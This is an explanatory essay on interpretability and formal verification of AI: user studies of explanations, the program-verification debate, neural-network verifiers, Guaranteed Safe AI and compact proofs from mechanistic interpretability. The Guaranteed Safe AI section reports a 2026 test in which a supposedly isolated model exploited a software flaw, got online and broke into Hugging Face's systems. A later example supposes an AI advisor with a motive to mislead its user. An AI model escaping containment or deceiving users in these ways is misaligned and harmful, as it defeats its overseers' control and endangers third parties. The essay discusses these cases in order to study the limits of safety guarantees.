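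*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) included the comparisons that the husky experiment lacked. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw the formula and its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave essentially the same predictions, so that only the presentation differed.

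The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who were shown the weights could see the cause of this mistake, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

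People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output, but seeing it made them worse at correcting a large mistake. A human-grounded evaluation that tested only how well people predicted the output would have favoured showing them the formula.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that the extra information might have distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note that pointed out its unusual combination of rooms. The note didn't mention that the formula was wrong, but it almost eliminated the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't. This is promising for incompletely specified problems, because a program can flag unusual cases even when nobody knows what fault they will expose. But even with the note, people who saw the formula did no better than people who didn't.

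The participants were lay people, and experts might do better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested clinicians with ordinary models and with deliberately biased ones in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. The clinicians read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

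The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians had an ordinary model with explanations, but biased models seriously reduced it. The explanations showed that the biased models used irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which clinicians know does not cause pneumonia. These explanations did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

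This is the closest of these experiments to the pneumonia case, where doctors recognised the asthma fault as soon as they saw the rule. But a doctor can read a rule about asthma as a claim and reject it, whereas with a highlighted region of an X-ray she has to work out what the model concluded from it. People may also find more faults when finding them is their job. The pneumonia researchers were reviewing a model before anyone used it, while Jabbour's clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

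Adebayo and colleagues asked their participants to assess the classifier rather than use it. None of the three kinds of explanation helped the participants who received no warning. One of the researchers was Been Kim, who had made the argument from incompleteness with Doshi-Velez.

One reason for this failure is that an explanation of a single prediction can reveal a cue only if the image contains it. If a model for knee arthritis relies on hospital tags but an engineer checks it on X-rays without them, no saliency map can highlight a tag, and the maps may look much like those of a sound model. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from faulty and sound models on ordinary images and found that none of the methods could conclusively expose the fault. Concept scores are also limited because somebody must name a concept before the method can test it.

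*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, concluding that some explanations made after training may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But it scores the explanation methods themselves, and an explanation can differ measurably between a faulty model and a sound one without a person noticing the difference or knowing what it means.

### Stating the claim so that it can fail

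The claim that "explanations make the effects of gaps visible" is hard to refute because it doesn't specify who will see the effects or how often. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability research has too many claims like this. Their example is the claim that neurons which respond to particular features are "the foundation" of how a neural network works. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" is undefined. They replace it with the prediction that disabling the neurons that respond to curves will make the network worse at recognising round objects, and that the most selective neurons will matter most. They also test this prediction against a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons.

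They also want researchers to compare explanations with a meaningless alternative. Earlier researchers who did this with saliency maps found that many resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the model.

The argument from incompleteness can be made refutable in the same way. We could take it to predict that people who don't know what is wrong with a model will reject it more often when shown explanations than when shown only its predictions, without also rejecting sound models more often. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment came close to testing this, and the prediction failed for all three methods.

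These explanations may have been the wrong kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people looking for bias need to know a model's general patterns, while people justifying one decision need the reasons for that decision. A saliency map covers a single prediction, whereas the pneumonia doctors could read a rule that applied to every patient. This is a reasonable argument for rules and readable models, but the apartment formula also applied to every case, and people who could read it still missed its mistake. Auditors who can examine a model's internal workings have further options that these participants lacked.

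*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so its positive result doesn't show that explanations help people find faults. Anything that persuades people to follow correct advice will raise their accuracy, even if it also makes them follow bad advice. In the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026, measures intended to improve reliance on AI helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

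Stories of explanations that exposed a surprising fault don't show how often explanations do so, because people rarely record the faults they overlooked. Researchers could collect faults that were found in other ways, such as through complaints or statistics, and check whether the developers had already seen an explanation that showed them. If developers had often seen such an explanation and missed the fault, explanations would be a much less reliable way to find faults than the success stories suggest.

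## What a proof of correct operation shows

People often miss faults in a model even when its explanations reveal them. A developer can depend less on people noticing faults by proving mathematically that a program works correctly. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested, but it can establish only that the program does what its specification requires.

### Proving that a program sorts

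Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. She specifies that the output must be in ascending order:

y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₘ

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list is useless, but a short, correct proof shows that it meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

To rule it out, she can add that the output must contain the same items as the input. But if she means only that every number in either list also appears in the other, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. She must require each number to appear equally often in both lists. Every list then has exactly one correct output, and a proof rules out all wrong answers. The proof doesn't rule out other problems, and the program could still take a year to finish or send a copy of the list to a stranger.

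A specification can require even less than ascending order. In *Fetzer*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) imagines a specification that is true whatever the program does. A single logical step then proves that any program meets it.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification and the system serve the real need. The proof about the empty list succeeds as verification, but its specification fails validation. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) describes a similar distinction that the computer scientist Maurer drew in 1979. He divided a proof of correctness into a formal step, from the program to the specification, and an informal step, from the specification to what users expect. He held that neither step is valid without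 the other.

For some small tasks, people can complete both steps. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and for each pair the circuit must output (x + y) mod 256. If that is all anyone wants from it, the specification is complete. If people also care about its speed, its power consumption or how it works in the heat, they need a longer specification, which may still omit something they care about.

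### The dispute over program verification

The computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, an early advocate of program verification, wrote that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone (quoted in Rapaport, 2012, *Can Programs Be Verified?*).

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that even mathematicians do not gain confidence this way. In 1879, for example, Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found its fatal flaw for 11 years. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, retelling it, simplifying it and using it in other work. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do this with proofs about programs. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification that no one would ever read, and concluded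 that no one would have good reason to believe it.

They also argued that real specifications are nothing like the one for sorting. The French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates to calculate its payroll. The specification of an operating system filled volumes, and nobody believed it was complete. People's requirements start out informal but a program is formal, so at least one step from one to the other must be informal. Programmers also revise a specification when a program fails, and revise the program with the specification in mind. After enough revisions, neither is an independent check on the other.

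De Millo and colleagues also worried about what people would do with a successful proof. A programmer who received the message "VERIFIED" would not know the limits within which the program worked or what would happen outside them. The designers of the programming language Euclid had already left out any special provision for run-time errors because they expected people to verify every program.

The replies mostly concerned the first argument. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, Dijkstra attacked a 1977 version of the paper as a caricature. He wrote that researchers did exchange and criticise proofs about programs, and that a skilled author avoids needless formal steps. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Leslie Lamport praised some of the paper's observations. But he thought it offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a kind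 of verification that only naive people advocated, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

Thirty years later, Asperti and colleagues could cite computers that check proofs. Programmers can trust a proof checker just as they trust a compiler, the program that translates their code for the machine, without reading its output. By then a computer had checked a formal proof of the four-colour theorem, and readers had missed the flaw in Kempe's earlier proof of that theorem for 11 years. A proof's length, even 20,000 lines, is therefore no longer a reason to disbelieve it. The argument about specifications has held up better. Asperti and colleagues answer it with Maurer's distinction, which accepts that one step is informal.

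### Programs on physical machines

Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, made a different objection, that no proof could guarantee a program's performance. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract procedure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and people can learn what a physical process does only from experience.

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviews the angry debate that followed. Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that engineers can describe a computer mathematically down to its logic gates, and that the remaining difference between a real gate and its description is too small to matter. They argued that if we rejected every such description, we would have to give up physics as well. Barwise thought Fetzer clearly distinguished a computer from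 a mathematical model of it, but that his critics were less clear. A theorem about the model holds for the machine if the model fits, and evidence that it fits usually comes from experience.

On this account, Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make anyone certain about a machine, but calculations cannot make anyone certain about a bridge either. Hoare had partly allowed for this when he wrote that confidence in a fully proved system would be limited only by the reliability of its electronics. That limit matters in practice because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

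### What verified systems have shown

De Millo and colleagues predicted that the message "VERIFIED" would never appear for a complex program in real use. The prediction has since turned out to be wrong for at least two well-known systems. One is seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do with the machine). The other is CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. Its developers have proved most of it correct.

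Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked a colleague what the seL4 team still tests. They test code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to confirm that its interface is what people intended, which is validation. Researchers who looked for bugs in C compilers found some in CompCert, but only in its unverified parts. Paulson concludes that bugs don't seem to turn up in verified code, and that Fetzer's argument works only against people who would stop testing. Paulson is a longstanding defender of verification and gives examples rather than a count, but the CompCert result is good evidence because the researchers were trying to find bugs.

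Both systems had a formal definition of correct behavior, which many machine learning systems lack. A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, and a formal definition of C specifies that meaning. Nobody has a comparable definition of a fair loan or a safe discharge from hospital.

### Proofs about neural networks

The formulas in a neural network are simple, but nobody writes down what the network should do in each case. It is typically built from units that add up their inputs with learned weights and then apply a function such as max(0, z), known as a ReLU. Take a tiny network with one input x and the output

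y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Testing cannot cover every x, so a verifier looks for a counterexample, an x in that range for which y > 1. If x is at least ½, the second unit gives 0 and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. If x is below ½, the first unit gives 0 and y = 1 − 2x, which is also at most 1. No counterexample exists, so the network meets the specification for every x in the range.

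Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰, too many to check one by one. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this exponential growth limits verification. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a way to avoid most of this checking. The verifier first solves the linear parts of the problem, temporarily allowing some units' outputs to be inconsistent with their inputs. It then repairs the inconsistencies, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. This method could verify networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

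The researchers tried Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its networks take in the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and choose between "clear of conflict" and weaker or stronger turns to the left or right. One proof covers the case where the other aircraft is close, directly ahead and flying towards the drone. Within set ranges of distance, angle and speed, the networks checked for this property never advise "clear of conflict". This holds for every combination of inputs in those ranges, including those no tester would try.

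A network that always advised a hard left turn would also have this property, just as the output of the program that returns an empty list is in ascending order. The property is useful only alongside others, and it concerns a single piece of advice. The proof doesn't establish that the sensors measured the distance correctly, that the drone turns in time, or that a series of such advice keeps the two aircraft apart.

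Verification tools have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020. The winning tool in 2026 calculates guaranteed upper and lower bounds on what each unit in a network can output. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. It runs on graphics processors and supports transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Even so, Ladner and colleagues call neural network verification an open problem.

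A typical task in the competition is to prove that small changes to one image can't change its label. If x is the image and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel, the property is

label(x′) = label(x) whenever |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel j

Such a proof rules out a real kind of failure, but it covers only images close to x and doesn't show that the original label was right. Researchers choose this property partly because they can write it down without defining what a cat or a pedestrian looks like.

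The language researchers use to write the properties has also limited which ones they can state. The older version could not express a property that involves running the same network more than once, such as "a higher income never lowers the applicant's score", which compares the network's outputs for two applicants. A version released in 2026 can describe several networks at once and removes some of the older version's restrictions.

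The gap Fetzer described between mathematics and machines has reappeared, and it can now be measured. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers as they calculate. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by less than a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules no longer let a tool refute a proof in this way, but Ladner and colleagues concede that the verdict on an extremely close case can still depend on the software that runs the network.

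The verifiers can also be wrong. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce a counterexample. If a tool wrongly claims a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the mistake could go unnoticed.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proofs to cover the effects of an AI system's outputs, not just the outputs themselves. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For collision avoidance,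 the world model would include how both aircraft move after each instruction, and the specification could set a minimum distance between them.

The world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that they have proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

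(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai*, by one of the paper's authors, therefore suggests guarantees for short periods, after which the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But ε measures how badly the model fits the world, and a developer can't calculate it for conditions nobody thought to include.

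A security test in July 2026 went wrong because of such a condition. According to Krentsel and colleagues, the testers assumed they had isolated an OpenAI model from the internet. The model exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with code packages, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A proof that the model could do no harm in an isolated environment would not have applied, because the environment wasn't isolated.

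The proponents answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It might include only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A proof based on a cautious claim like this holds in every case the claim allows. But people are much less predictable than temperatures, so a model that allowed for everything a person might do in response to a chatbot would probably be too broad to prove anything useful.

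### Whether the specification is the missing part

Even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to write the safety specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every situation). They admit that even a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot is hard to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could use a proxy for harm, but a proxy that works in ordinary situations may fail once a capable system optimises for it.

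If an incomplete specification is what prevents people from optimising and evaluating a system, then a method that starts from a specification seems to assume the problem away. One of the proponents' answers is that safety doesn't require a full account of what people want, only a description of the situations the system must stay out of. A DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens would be valuable even though nobody has defined harm in general. This is a good answer for dangers that people can list, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

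Developers can also pair an advanced system with a simple backup that they trust. They need to prove only that the advanced system never enters a situation the backup couldn't recover from. For a drone, the backup might level off and land. Someone still has to define which situations are safe, but that is easier than specifying good flying. The approach suits chatbots less well, since a backup can't undo the effects of advice that a person has already followed. In a comment on the reply to critics, one reader asks how anyone would write a specification that forbids an AI system to exploit human psychology.

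The proponents also suggest using other AI systems to find gaps in a draft specification by generating surprising cases that it allows. This could have exposed the program that returns an empty list. People would still have to judge each case, and the search could miss the same gaps that they had missed.

Finally, the proponents point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what a system should do. Outsiders can at least criticise an explicit specification, as they can a safety case. This is a fair defence of writing specifications down, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee, because people may assume that a guarantee also covers what the specification leaves out.

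Another commenter, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the most capable AI systems to argue that it is needed. The commenter adds that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if anyone believed in the guarantee. This second criticism is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal signs that the model is wrong. The first is harder to answer without a working example outside those closed domains.

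The pneumonia project shows how a program could be proved to meet its specification and still have a serious fault. Suppose a hospital required proof that its program never sends home a patient whose risk of death exceeds 1 per cent. The verifier would need a world model to calculate that risk. If the developers built the model from the records of hospital patients, it would include the lower death rate of asthmatics who had received intensive care. The program could then meet the specification for every possible patient and still send home asthmatics who would die without that care. Dalrymple and colleagues favour world models that experts can read and audit. A doctor who audited this one might well notice the asthma pattern, but the verifier would miss it because its proof assumes that the world model is correct.

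## Mechanistic explanation in place of proof

A verifier can only compare a model with its specification. If the specification is incomplete, finding out how the model works may be more useful than proving that it does what the specification says. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how neural networks work by identifying what their internal parts do.

### Mechanisms and laws

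In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that a scientific explanation is a sound deduction with at least one general law among its premises. On this view, a heated metal rod gets longer because all metals expand when heated. The law must be more than a coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give the example of a school board whose members all happen to be bald. The fact that they are all bald would not explain why any one member is bald.

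A deduction can let us predict that a heated rod will expand without showing how heat lengthens it. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting state to a final one. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen gave a similar account in 2005, based on a system's parts, what each part does and how they are organised. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies this idea to the rod. Heat makes the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously, the vibration increases the average distance between them, and the rod gets longer.

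An engineer who only needs to leave the right gap between two rails can use the law. If she has to work with an unfamiliar material, the mechanism is more useful, because she can ask whether its atoms behave the same way.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a neural network. It must concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to real parts of the network, trace the causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false. The parts are usually features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something in the input, and circuits, which connect features.

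### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

Two programs can calculate the average of a and b in different ways:

(a + b)/2

a + (b − a)/2

Their outputs are the same, so someone who explained the second program by describing the first would predict every answer correctly and still be wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such an explanation behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. To be explanatorily faithful, an explanation must also predict the activity inside the network. If sᵢ is the activity it predicts at layer i and aᵢ is the real activity, then

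sᵢ ≈ aᵢ at every layer i

for whatever range of inputs the explanation is meant to cover. An auditor who tests a bank's stated rule on altered loan applications checks only the first kind of faithfulness, because she compares only the decisions.

It is also not enough to find a pattern of activity in the network that goes with some property, such as a patient having asthma, because the network might never use that pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that the pattern represents asthma. The pattern must carry information about asthma, removing that information must make the network worse at its task, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent a patient. For example, copying the pattern into the network's activity for a patient without asthma should make the network more likely to treat that patient as asthmatic.

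### What a mechanism adds and what it leaves out

Before anyone can prove something about a model, someone must write down the property to prove. The case for using mechanisms instead is that people can inspect a mechanism first and object afterwards, as doctors could with the asthma rule. Someone still has to notice the problem, which the clinicians and lay people in earlier experiments often failed to do.

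The cost is that an explanation covers only the parts it explains. Suppose researchers have worked out most of how a lender's model calculates a credit score. Then

score(x) = m(x) + r(x)

where m is the part they can explain and r is the remainder. The lender refuses anyone who scores below 600, and the researchers have established that r never exceeds 20 points in either direction. Their explanation settles the decision for an applicant whose explained score is 650. For an applicant at 610 it doesn't, because the remainder could push the score below 600.

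A small average remainder can also be misleading. If r is −20 points for 1 applicant in 100 and zero for everyone else, its average size is 0.2 points. An auditor might call the explanation almost perfect, although the model could be taking 20 points from every member of a small minority.

Dykstra calls a person's understanding of a system partial rather than imperfect, because they may understand some parts accurately and others not at all. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description if those people can't understand its limits. On either view, researchers need to find out how much their explanation leaves out, and one way is to try to base a proof on it.

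### How a small network finds the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) chose a task with an obvious right answer. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

A transformer uses a step called attention to decide how much each item in its input should influence the output. In these networks, larger numbers got more attention. Adding 1 to a number multiplied its attention by about 3.44 on average, so among four numbers t₁ to t₄, the share that went to tⱼ was roughly

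3.44^tⱼ / (3.44^t₁ + 3.44^t₂ + 3.44^t₃ + 3.44^t₄)

The network then copied the numbers to its output in proportion to the attention each received. If the input is 60, 57, 50 and 20, the 60 gets about 98 per cent of the attention and the network outputs 60. If the input is 60, 59, 59 and 59, the 60 gets about 53 per cent and the three 59s share the rest. The network should still output 60, but by a much smaller margin.

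The researchers also checked the other parts of the network. One part responded to the order of the numbers, which shouldn't matter for this task, and removing it left average accuracy almost unchanged. Copying worked less well for numbers below about 7, but only about 1 input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

This is a mechanistic explanation in Bechtel and Abrahamsen's sense because it identifies the parts, what each does and how they combine to produce the answer. It is approximate, since the attention scores don't follow the formula exactly and the parts that seemed not to matter still have small effects.

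### Turning the mechanism into a proof

The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy. The simplest way is to run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. For lists of length four, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The number grows so fast with length that the researchers found this method feasible only for lists of up to four.

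A shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The last number matters because the network gives its answer at that position. For the input 12, 50, 31, 8, the proof checks simpler inputs made from 50, 8 and 12, and others made from 50, 8 and 31. Roughly, a mixture of 12 and 31 can't interfere with the network's answer more than the worse of the two would on its own. If the network is right on all the simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of how many different numbers the network can take as input.

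Sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that small numbers get little attention. They assume that the input contains whichever number well below the largest would do the most harm, instead of checking each one. This assumption would greatly weaken the proven bound if small numbers had much influence, but in these networks they have little.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
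|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ (34 million) |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ (2.1 million) |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 34.9% | 2²¹ (2.1 million) |

The cubic proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof, but its guarantee is a further 25 points lower, at 70.2 per cent. The networks are still right 99.92 per cent of the time, but the sub-cubic proof could not rule out mistakes on the remaining 29.8 per cent of inputs.

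The last two rows of the table show how knowing more about a network can improve a guarantee without extra computation. Suppose two parts of a network, f and g, both depend on some quantity y. When y is 1, f contributes −10 and g contributes +10. When y is 2, both contribute 0, so the total is always 0. A crude proof adds the worst value of each part, −10 for f and 0 for g, which gives a lower bound of −10. The total can't be that low, because the two worst values occur at different values of y. If the researchers know that g depends almost entirely on y, they can add its average effect at each y to f before looking for the worst case, and the proof then gives the correct minimum of 0. The same adjustment raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

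### Why unexplained noise weakens the guarantee

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by deleting the parts it doesn't cover and checking whether the network still works. A proof, however, must cover the case where the unexplained parts take whatever values would harm the network's performance most, because the explanation doesn't rule those values out.

In the networks that find the largest number, attention rises with the size of the number, and this one pattern accounts for nearly all the attention scores. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The scores come from multiplying four tables of numbers, and Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately to save work. The error in each was small. But when they assumed in the proof that the four errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made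 the guarantee useless.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how uncertainty builds up from one layer to the next:

εₗ = K × εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, K is the most that the layer can magnify an error it receives, and δₗ is the new error the explanation makes at that layer. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers the largest possible error is

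0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23

or more than 1,000 times the error that any one layer adds. In a real network, most errors probably cancel or fade, but a proof can't assume this without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand of why the errors stay small. They suggest that researchers might settle for an estimate based on typical errors, which would be more informative but would no longer be a guarantee.

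Even a perfect explanation would leave the problem that people turned to mechanisms to avoid. The statement that Gross and colleagues prove has the form

E[f(label, output)] ≥ b

where b is the guaranteed level and f is a formal measure of success. For this task, f is 1 if the output is the largest number and 0 otherwise. For a fair loan or a safe discharge from hospital, someone would have to write f, and the proof would cover only what they included. A person who reads the mechanism can apply an unwritten standard to it. Once researchers convert the mechanism into a proof, they need a written standard again.

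### Proofs as a test of explanations

Compact proofs are useful even when nobody needs the guarantee, because they show how good an explanation is. A better explanation should allow a stronger guarantee, a shorter proof or both.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this test to investigate a disagreement between two earlier teams about how small networks combine rearrangements. Given two shuffles of five cards, for example, such a network must name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. The two teams had proposed incompatible mechanisms. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had overlooked and used it to combine parts of the two accounts.

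The method first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of shuffles, it calculates how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised network, and how much the real network could differ from the idealised one. If the lead is bigger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. If the explanation is false, the idealised network differs a lot from the real one, so the guarantee is weak but still true.

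Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful guarantee by itself. The new one guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in a third of the time brute force would take. The saving is modest because there are only 120 ways to arrange five cards, which makes 14,400 pairs. The guarantee alone also doesn't show whether the other 55 per cent use a different mechanism or the proof is too crude for them.

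The need for a proof can also expose a missing step in an explanation. Networks that do clock arithmetic, where 10 + 5 = 3 on a 12-hour clock, are a classic subject in this field. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that a well-known explanation of such a network described a sensible algorithm but not how one layer carried out its part. Another team had listed what that kind of layer does for every input, but such a list, though accurate, is as long as the thing it describes and would be impractical for larger inputs. According to Wu and colleagues, later researchers found that the layer approximates an integral, and used this to calculate limits on its error without trying every pair of inputs.

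Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in many layers of a network with one shared set of features. In principle, one general procedure could then turn any crosscoder into a proof. The method gives useful limits within a single layer of one type, but the errors are too large to guarantee anything useful about a complete model, even a small one that writes children's stories. When the researchers replaced one layer's activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction, they preserved more than 90 per cent of the layer's contribution for the first layer but only 13 per cent for the last.

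The difficulty arises partly because many features affect the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained some crosscoders to concentrate each neuron's activity in one feature. With these, in a middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron preserved 63 per cent of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as the gold standard for evaluating explanations, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to scale them to much larger models.

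### Assurance without reasons

The brute-force proof establishes a network's accuracy without explaining why the network is accurate. A more extreme example is the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Your friend is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He hides both balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

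(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,000,000

After 20 correct answers he has excellent evidence that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such proofs to an oracle, which makes predictions without explaining them. Someone might believe an oracle because its past predictions came true, but can't examine its reasons. In their example, an AI system advises a user to buy a stock. The user might want to know what about the business makes the stock a good purchase, especially if the system could have aims of its own and a motive to mislead her.

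How much this matters depends on whether the statement covers everything a person wants to know. A bank could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it applied an approved model to a customer's data, without revealing the model. This would answer a customer who suspected the bank of secretly using a different model, but it would not help one who thought the approved model was itself unfair, because the proof would not show whether that model is fair.

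People have less need for reasons when they can state the property completely. For example, a person can be sure that two balls differ in colour without knowing why. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want reasons especially when the stakes are high. Reasons are also useful when a problem is incompletely specified, because a person can check them against knowledge she never wrote down. A compact proof provides both kinds of evidence, since it guarantees a stated property and also gives an explanation that people can use to raise objections the property doesn't cover.

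### Whether a network has one correct explanation

If several mechanisms fit a network equally well, a person who objects to one of them may be objecting to something the network doesn't do. Take a tiny network with two inputs, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. It has two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. One researcher says that h₁ counts the inputs that are 1, and that the network subtracts 2 if the count reaches 2. Another says that h₁ detects "at least one", h₂ detects "both", and the network computes "at least one but not both". Both accounts fit all four input combinations and refer to the same units, and anyone can check them against the formulas.

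*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) investigates this problem in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Different circuits within a network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm and looking for it inside the network didn't solve the problem, because several algorithms could match the same network. The result shows that more than one explanation of a network can pass the field's usual tests. The networks computed simple logical functions, so we can't tell from this result how often the same thing happens in a language model.

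Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, by contrast, that each network has a unique ideal explanation. They adapt a philosophical defense of science, which holds that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activity at every layer of a network, including when researchers interfere with the network, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the network to work quite differently.

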